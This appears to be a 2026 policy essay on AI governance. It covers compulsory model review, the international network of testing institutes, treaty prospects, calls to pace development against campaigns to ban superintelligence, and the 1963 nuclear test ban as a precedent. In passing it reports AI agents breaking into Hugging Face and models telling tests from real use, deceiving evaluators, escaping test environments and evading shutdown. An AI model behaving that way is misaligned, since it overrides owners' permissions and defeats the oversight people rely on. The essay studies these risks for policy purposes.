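The bill could still move the country closer to a pause. If the NSA recommended a safeguard that nobody knew how to build, the developer would generally have to keep the model off the market until someone worked it out. Officials would get practice at blocking releases, and companies would get used to it. Congress could later apply the same rule to training. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were already seeking a similar power in September. But their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and legislators who vote for a review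 in order to win a race have not agreed to a slowdown.

Even compulsory review would be hard to enact. The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted with them.

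The election brought in one new member, William Lawrence of Michigan, who wants more than a review. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that he called for a pause on AI development. He built his campaign around opposition to data centres in his area, and voters elsewhere passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. His campaign and those measures had little to do with what the Commerce Department's testing centre had or had not published.

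## The international network of institutes and the prospect of a treaty

A pause passed by Congress would bind companies only in the United States. A global pause needs an agreement between governments, especially the United States and China, which make the most powerful models. In 2024 nine countries and the European Union linked their testing institutes in an international network. People who see the institutes as a step towards a pause might hope the network leads to a treaty. Staff who test models together could come to agree about the danger, and their governments might then find it easier to negotiate limits.

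### Four summits

The network came out of a series of summits whose names suggest that governments changed their minds about what to discuss. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington research institute CSIS, the Bletchley Declaration treated AI safety as a science of evaluating, preventing and mitigating the risks of advanced AI. The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept to this subject. Companies signed safety commitments for their most advanced models, and governments agreed to connect their institutes.

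The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was the AI Action Summit. Jackson (2024) had reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the institutes would have to show progress in testing by then so that discussions of regulation could move forward. But Donald Trump took office before the summit, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

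Safety returned to the international agenda after the incidents of summer 2026. On 9 November, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting of governments and companies. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) includes loss of control among the risks to reduce. Developers who signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

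Nine national governments signed, but only four (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) belong to the network. Neither the United States nor China signed. So the network's members do not act as a bloc even on a text that carries no penalties.

### What the network was meant to do

The Seoul Statement of Intent, the network's founding document, mentions advancing the science of AI safety and making the institutes' work compatible, but sets no specific goals. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

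Few of the early arguments for the network were about stopping AI development. CSIS thought that shared definitions would lower barriers to trade, and that working alongside the EU's AI Office would give the United States some influence over rules that mostly affect American companies. It compared AI safety to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. Elizabeth Kelly, then the American institute's director, told CSIS that safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption and so drives innovation. Campaigners who suspect that the institutes help AI companies could quote her as evidence, although a government that wanted to stop AI development would also need AI safety work.

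The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They signed a mission statement on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. They and several nonprofits announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as child sexual abuse material and content used for fraud.

They also discussed their first joint test, which assessed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often it used information from outside the material it was supposed to use. None of these measures shows whether a model could escape human control. But Jackson reports that the exercise drew attention to how much small differences in method can affect results. Such differences would matter a great deal if two governments had to agree that a model was too dangerous.

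In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the work as a way to build public trust and so help people adopt AI.

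The American centre's stated purpose is different. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims would be a difficult starting point for a treaty with China.

### Coordination in name only?

The network's coordinating role may seem to have become nominal. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, on the website of Britain's AISI, sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. They include advice that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that tests need clear objectives and that reports should make their main findings easy to understand.

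The first full guidance followed in July, twenty months after the San Francisco meeting. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out how to interpret the results, as well as attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The omitted areas matter most to someone worried about loss of control, and OpenAI's agents were attacking a real company that same month.

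But the network still does some work. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its members have divided up several of the questions they could not settle in February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, since a model with tools can do more than the model alone. Canada's wrote about how much testers should publish, and France's about what to test first when money is short. The members plan to work on agents next.

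The network therefore coordinates how institutes test models and report the results, but not how governments respond. Its guidance contains no procedure for members to follow if one finds a dangerous model. This is less of a decline than the change of name suggests, because the Seoul statement never gave the network any power over governments' decisions. The Paris declaration could give it more to do. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, and recognised that the network could help make results comparable.

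### What a treaty would need

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could go ahead without catastrophic risks. States would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and check how they are used. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify.

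The draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of calculations used to train a model. EU law already uses a threshold of this kind, placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a treaty banned training above that level. A data centre running at 10^17 calculations per second, the size at which ControlAI would start to require licences, would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the limit. A hundred such centres working together at full efficiency would need less than 12 days. Inspectors who looked at each centre separately could easily miss this, so they would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

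A treaty would also need inspectors with a right of entry and a way to settle disputes when one state accuses another of cheating. The table compares these needs with the network's work.

| Part of a treaty | What the network offers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Guidance on automated tests | Guidance on agents and safeguards; agreed levels at which to stop |
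| Limits on training | No common limit, though the EU applies a threshold at home | A figure all parties accept, and someone with authority to lower it |
| Tracking chips and checking their use | Not part of its guidance | Records from chip makers and data centres, which states would have to compel |
| Inspection | Staff who know how to examine models | A legal right to enter sites at home and abroad |
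| Ban on dangerous research | Some expertise in judging what is dangerous | National laws and people to enforce them |
| Disputes | Common methods that could narrow disagreements about a test | A body with authority to decide, and agreed consequences |

The network has made the most progress on testing, where the choice of method can easily change the result. Suppose a treaty required developers to stop training when a model scored 50% on a hacking test. One institute gives every model the same prompts, and the new model scores 40%. Another adjusts its prompts to get the model's best performance, and the model scores 60%. Training could continue under the first result but would have to stop under the second. The network helps prevent such disagreements by advising testers always to grade answers in the same way, but to adapt their prompts when they want to know the most a model can do.

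Even with good guidance, a government that wanted its own companies to continue could cheat by trying less hard to bring out what their models can do. Other states would want to repeat the test, which would mean giving foreign testers access to some of the country's most valuable technology.

Secrecy causes another problem. The guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private, because a model trained on a test will score better on it. The Canadian institute favours withholding details of biological and cyber tests so that nobody can misuse them. Both precautions are sensible, but a state told to halt a project because of a secret test would have to trust whoever ran it. Allies may trust each other that much, but the United States and China probably would not at present.

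The network's work on testing is better suited to a conditional pause, which depends on tests, than to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, which relies mainly on limits to computing power and research. The institutes could not enforce those limits alone, because most cannot compel companies to do anything even in their own countries. Rost treats nuclear inspection under a treaty and Britain's testing of models before release as separate types of oversight. States could turn an institute into an inspectorate, but they would need new laws at home and each other's consent. They might find it simpler to create a new body and hire some of the institutes' staff.

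Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. If they are right on both points, persuading governments would help more than further technical preparation by the institutes.

### A common account of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report might help with that persuading. It began with an agreement at Bletchley to give governments a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, like those the ozone negotiators used. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, chairs it. According to AI Safety Asia (2026), Britain's institute helped host a reception in New Delhi in February to launch the 2026 edition.

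The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In early 2026, it judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It warned that models were getting better at telling a test from real use. Ministers could cite the first finding to support waiting, or the other two to support binding limits. The report appeared five months before the Hugging Face break-in, so its account of what agents can do dated quickly.

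Governments have made little visible use of the report to argue for limits. The Paris declaration lists the efforts it builds on, including the Seoul commitments and a UN Security Council meeting in September, but does not mention the report. When Lord Hunt called for a moratorium in Britain, he quoted the AI Security Institute and MI5. Andy Burnham relied on a letter from the institute's directors. Politicians may prefer a warning from their own officials, who can answer questions and whose judgement domestic opponents find harder to dismiss. Officials may also have absorbed the report's ideas without citing it. The Paris declaration uses much of the same language about loss of control, but so do many other documents.

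### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The agreement that matters most for a global pause, between the US and China, began outside the network of institutes. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalise it. On 20 September, after talks with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue now existed. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

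Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

The network does not seem to have helped bring about the channel. China is not a member, and presidents and economic officials announced the channel. Unofficial contacts between experts are a more plausible technical influence. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in an unofficial dialogue about AI and national security, and discusses both countries' concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Such talks could have shown officials where agreement was possible, but it is hard to trace the two presidents' decision to them.

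Chinese experts now also name many of the same dangers, without having joined the network. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* describes a Chinese safety framework that lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments. The framework is guidance and gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to monitor a model's training. But negotiators would at least not have to persuade the other side that these risks exist.

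AI Safety Asia argues that joint testing builds trust, which lets regulators call each other in a crisis and compare what they know. US and Chinese political leaders agreed on an AI incident channel first, and technical staff may now have to make it work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a system requiring large companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions.

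Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent also spoke of sharing best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The network has already published some of these practices, and anyone in China can read them. They would be a real contribution to US–China cooperation, but they would help after a political agreement rather than bring one about.

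The Shenzhen meeting produced nothing close to a pause. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on developing more capable systems, and Bessent insisted that American companies had to keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had suggested after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

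Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. Enforcing the rule requires knowing who is using which chips and where, and enforcing a treaty would require much the same information. American export controls may therefore do more than the network of institutes to develop the tools for monitoring a pause. But China opposed the rule and has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. A halt agreed now would leave China slightly behind the United States, and agreement on how to test models would not make that more acceptable to China.

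## The 2026 proposals to slow development and the campaign for a ban

In the second half of 2026, people who build advanced AI began asking for ways to slow its development, while campaigners and a few legislators were trying to ban superintelligence. Both groups cited the same events, especially the July break-in at Hugging Face, and wanted the attention of the same officials and journalists. If moderate proposals take support away from a ban, signs of this should have appeared that autumn, because the moderates now included the heads of some of the largest AI companies.

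### The employees' letter

In late July, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too quickly for anyone to understand or control it. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace.

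An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the total soon passed 1,200. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The employees wanted it to be possible to slow development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some had doubts even about this. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing development should take. Some of the 2026 signers wanted less than a reader might assume, whereas many who signed the 2023 letter for a six-month pause had wanted something stronger. The 2026 signatures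 are therefore poor evidence of how many employees would support a pause.

The letter's wording made it easier for frontier lab employees to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the organisers for writing about "pacing" instead of a pause, and for asking for preparation but not for immediate intervention. He endorsed the letter, though he would have gone further and been more explicit about extinction.

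OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. He said this on 28 July, more than a month before the best-known appeal for pacing.

### Amodei's three steps

That appeal came on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, which had shown him what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire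 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models show both behaviours, so researchers now have something to study. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

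Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who would work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

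Anthropic committed only to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing while it argued for slowing down.

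Embedded evaluators could see things that a government institute usually cannot, such as a problem during training or an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But a company that invites evaluators in can also restrict what they see. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had not given evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He still thought it was good that the companies were letting evaluators in.

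### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court.

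Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee would receive both sets of reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

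Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord adopted the outside checks from Amodei's plan but not the slowdown they were supposed to verify.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to go much further. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, they announced their bill on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay. They introduced it on 23 September.

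Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

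The performance test could apply broadly. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, wrote in a comment on the employees' letter that leading companies were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure. If he is right, the ban might soon apply to the companies' main products, and a lawyer could argue that it already does. Alex Sobel's British bill avoids this problem by defining superintelligence only by its threat to national security.

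The American bill would also pause work on less capable systems. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU imposes extra duties on developers of systems at about this level, but the bill would make them stop work. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

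The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their development and use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls.

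This plan treats testing as compatible with prohibition. The department would need people who can find dangerous abilities in a model, and the American testing centre would be an obvious place to recruit them. The condition for ending the pause gives AI companies a reason to want the regulator well staffed quickly, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever controls hiring. A president could try to end the pause sooner by filling the posts in a hurry, or could prolong it by leaving some empty.

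### Does slowing down reduce the danger?

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, had rejected the moderate approach before Amodei's essay. In June he wrote in the magazine Persuasion that testing models before release and controlling exports "fall far short" of what is necessary. He thinks such measures treat AI as a powerful weapon that humans might misuse, whereas superintelligence would pursue its own objectives without human control. He argued that developers do not understand how their current systems work and that no technical method is in sight for controlling AI far smarter than people. Discovering through tests that a system was uncontrollable would not give anyone a way to control it.

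Miotti made the same argument about pacing in September. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he claimed that slowing down on the way to superintelligence "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. He wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence and let companies continue with other kinds of AI. Sanders made a similar point when he introduced his bill, saying that people heading for a cliff hit the brakes instead of easing off the accelerator.

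Amodei and Miotti mainly disagree about whether researchers can learn to control much more capable AI. If researchers can, an extra two years might make a real difference. Otherwise, the delay would only postpone the danger, though campaigners could use the time to win support for a ban.

But the delay could also make a ban harder to enforce. In his June essay, Miotti warned that within a few years, better algorithms and chips might let people build superintelligence with so few resources that inspectors couldn't detect it. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, as Thomas Larsen assumed in 2023, a dangerous project would need less than a sixth as much computing power after two years. Pacing might slow this improvement at participating companies, but not elsewhere. Two extra years would help the campaign for a ban only if it used them to get something enforceable.

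Evaluators could also be useful to Miotti, who wants countries to verify that nobody is building superintelligence. He relies mostly on the narrow supply chain for chips and on satellite images of data centres, which cannot show what a company is training. Evaluators with an employee's access could find out, if a law required the company to let them in and allow them to report what they found.

### Support for pacing, with more or less attached

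The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, welcomed calls for pacing but did not think they were enough. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release. Companies would be liable for harm, and executives could face criminal charges if the harm was serious. Countries would exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

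Amodei had written that companies must pursue self-improvement very carefully, "if at all", so he and Aguirre were fairly close on this point. But Amodei still expected the companies to have a large say in how far to go. ControlAI's British bill also targets self-improvement.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, was less sure that anyone should slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published after the employees' letter, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed measures that would be worth having even if automated research turned out not to be dangerous. They wanted to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without putting careful companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. They also wanted people to get the benefits of existing AI at least as quickly as before.

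Companies would voluntarily publish more about how far they had automated their research, while Congress would require them to disclose how they manage the risks and to report incidents. If pacing development became necessary, the government would set danger thresholds in advance. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of its existing AI. These thresholds could be unclear, which was also a problem with Anthropic's scaling policy.

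Fist and colleagues were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm. But they recommended developing technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other, and improving the government's ability to understand automated research. A global pause would need both. Someone who opposes a pause could therefore still help make one possible, if legislators fund this work and go beyond voluntary disclosure.

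### Who gained in the autumn

| Date in 2026 | Proposals to slow down | Campaign for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| June | | Miotti calls for an international prohibition |
| Late July | Employees publish their letter; Altman speaks of pacing | |
| 3 September | | Sanders and Casar announce their bill |
| 8–11 September | | Sobel introduces his bill; more than 70 British parliamentarians support it |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | |
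| 22–23 September | The UN secretary-general calls for "responsible pacing"; Altman and Amodei brief the Security Council | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | |
| November | Amodei asks for legislation | |

It is unclear whether the company heads' statements won the ban any support among legislators. The British parliamentarians wrote to the prime minister the day before Amodei published his essay, and Miotti connects their letter with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic three days earlier. Altman had talked about pacing in July, so he could have influenced some of the parliamentarians, but the campaign had recruited most of its supporters well before then.

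In the United States, Sanders and Casar had already announced their bill when Amodei wrote. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. Stan's account of the bill's introduction three weeks later names only Sanders and Casar as sponsors. William Lawrence, who wants a pause, won a House seat in November, but he had campaigned mainly against data centres.

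Coverage is harder to judge. *Time* published Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. An article in *Time* is good coverage for a campaigner, but according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concern about AI safety had already gone mainstream when Coxon resigned. The company heads probably did more to spread their own idea. Ten days after Amodei's essay, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. He might have asked for something stronger if company heads had not supplied the phrase, but he might equally have said less.

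Company heads gave the campaign useful quotations. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as arguing that AI companies' leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology", so society should not let them make it more advanced. Sanders accepted their description of the problem but rejected their solution. Campaigners did not need the pacing essay for such quotations, since in June Miotti was already quoting Altman on the threat from superhuman AI and Amodei's remark that researchers understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside a model.

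There is no clear public example before December of an official citing the accord as a reason to reject a binding law. Trump's main refusals came before the accord. He dismissed Amodei's proposal soon after it appeared, and on 22 September he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The accord's signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

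Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came closest to offering the reassurance that campaigners fear when he wrote that the commitments should give people "more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. The accord did not stop the legislators Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler from introducing their bill for compulsory review six weeks after the ceremony, although Gottheimer had announced the bill before the accord existed.

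Amodei also wanted binding legislation after signing the voluntary accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he cites the accord as support for outside evaluators, then calls for a law on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators, the pace of development, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas.

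But Amodei was no closer to supporting a pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states would not apply to a pause that included everyone, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want one. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano had openly shared their views on that question in 2023.

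No prominent supporter of a ban settled for pacing either. Miotti and Sanders rejected it. Aguirre welcomed it and asked for more. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the employees' letter in July, still complained in December that tests and audits might lack enforcement. But a campaign's leaders are the people least likely to give it up. If pacing drew support away from a ban, it probably did so among undecided legislators who chose a milder bill, and they would have had no reason to say publicly that they had once considered a ban.

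### The radical flank effect

A campaign for a ban might also change how people receive the moderate proposals, an influence known as the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderate proposals look more reasonable by comparison, or if opponents accept them to avoid a ban. It is negative if opponents treat the two demands as the same and the moderates lose support. The campaign could therefore be worthwhile even if it never wins a ban, or harmful even if it persuades some people.

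The order of events in September suggests that the call for a ban helped win milder measures, but other causes may explain them. Sanders and Casar announced a ban, Amodei asked for a slowdown, and the White House and six companies then agreed to outside audits. But Amodei had already signed the employees' letter in July, and he attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the break-in. The Western Journal describes the accord as an attempt to avoid heavy regulation. That could mean a ban, but the companies had more reason to worry about compulsory review or state laws, which were much more likely to pass.

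The Institute for Progress offers more direct evidence that fear of a drastic measure can lead people to recommend a moderate one. Fist and colleagues say that one reason to prepare now is the risk of a political backlash that leads to badly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Sanders and Miotti wanted a different drastic measure.

There are also hints that the campaign for a ban hurt the proposals to slow development. The employees avoided the word "pause", presumably because some of them would not have signed otherwise. Mowshowitz complained that many opponents ignored the difference between pacing and a pause anyway. But the most powerful critics had other objections. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's development. Both would probably have disliked pacing just as much if nobody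 had proposed a ban.

These events cannot show which effect was larger, because Coxon's resignation, the British bill, the parliamentarians' letter and Amodei's essay all came within five days, and everyone involved already knew about the break-in. A survey experiment could separate such influences, but officials and company heads were exposed to all of them at once.

The same difficulty affects Britain's institute. Its directors' warning in November may have sounded more moderate to Andy Burnham because more than 70 parliamentarians had already asked him for a ban. But the warning itself, or the cyberattack he was dealing with, could have led him to propose independent checks anyway.

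## The 1963 test ban treaty and the movement against nuclear weapons

It is too early to know how the moderate AI proposals of 2026 will affect the campaign for a ban, but we can see what happened to the movement against nuclear weapons in a similar situation. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. Within a few years, the large movement that had wanted much more had almost disappeared. This is one of the best examples for the view that small measures drain support for large ones.

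### What campaigners wanted and what they got

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and the wind carried radioactive dust, or fallout, long distances. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the alarm this caused. An American test series in 1954 spread ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, with fatal results among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. By 1959 American wheat and milk contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, and scientists were warning of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

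Two of the main campaign groups began in November 1957. The American National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) put a test ban first, but it had also sought to abolish nuclear weapons since its founding, according to *After 40 Years' Work, Nation's Largest Peace Group Welcomes Nuclear Test Ban* (1996), a statement it issued under its later name, Peace Action. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. It also called for an end to testing and a general disarmament agreement.

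The American public agreed with the movement about testing. In late 1959, when the nuclear powers had paused their tests, 77% of Americans wanted the pause to continue.

A permanent ban on all tests was hard to verify. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept only three, and in April he withdrew that offer. The Americans and British had already suggested a narrower treaty that left out underground tests, which each country could verify with its own instruments. When 34 senators backed this idea in May, President Kennedy at first worried that it would hurt his efforts to get a complete ban.

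The three governments settled for the narrower treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, they signed it on 5 August 1963 and it came into force on 10 October. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but countries could still test underground and build as many bombs as they liked. SANE had helped bring about the treaty through its co-chairman, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

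### What happened afterwards

Both superpowers moved their tests underground. Boyer writes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some with bombs 50 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. This comparison exaggerates the increase, because the United States did not test for nearly three of the earlier five years, but it does show that American testing continued on a large scale. The weapons also improved, and by the 1970s one American missile could carry up to 16 warheads, each aimed at a different target.

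The movement, meanwhile, shrank by most measures.

| Measure | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who called war, especially nuclear war, the country's most urgent problem | 64% (1959) | 16% (1965) |
| Americans who listed nuclear war among the two or three most important problems | | 2% (1969) |
| Delegates at the conventions of the Student Peace Union, an American campus group | Hundreds (around 1960) | 25 (spring 1964) |
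| People on Easter marches against nuclear weapons, all countries | About 200,000 (1962) | 500,000 (1964) |
| CND's national membership | No national membership | 1,500 (1967) |

The Student Peace Union disbanded after its 1964 convention, less than a year after the treaty. American magazines also published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The fall in the polls from 64% to 16% took place over six years that included both the Cuban missile crisis and the treaty, so it doesn't show which of them reduced people's worry. CND's low figure for 1967 is a little misleading, because until then supporters had joined local branches instead of the national organisation.

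The historian Lawrence Wittner, in his chapter *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (in Fink, Gassert and Junker, 2013), reports that the number of Easter marchers more than doubled between 1962 and 1964, as the marches spread from 13 countries to 20. This growth suggests that the 1963 treaty did not immediately weaken the movement everywhere. Wittner dates the collapse of the international campaign to the late 1960s.

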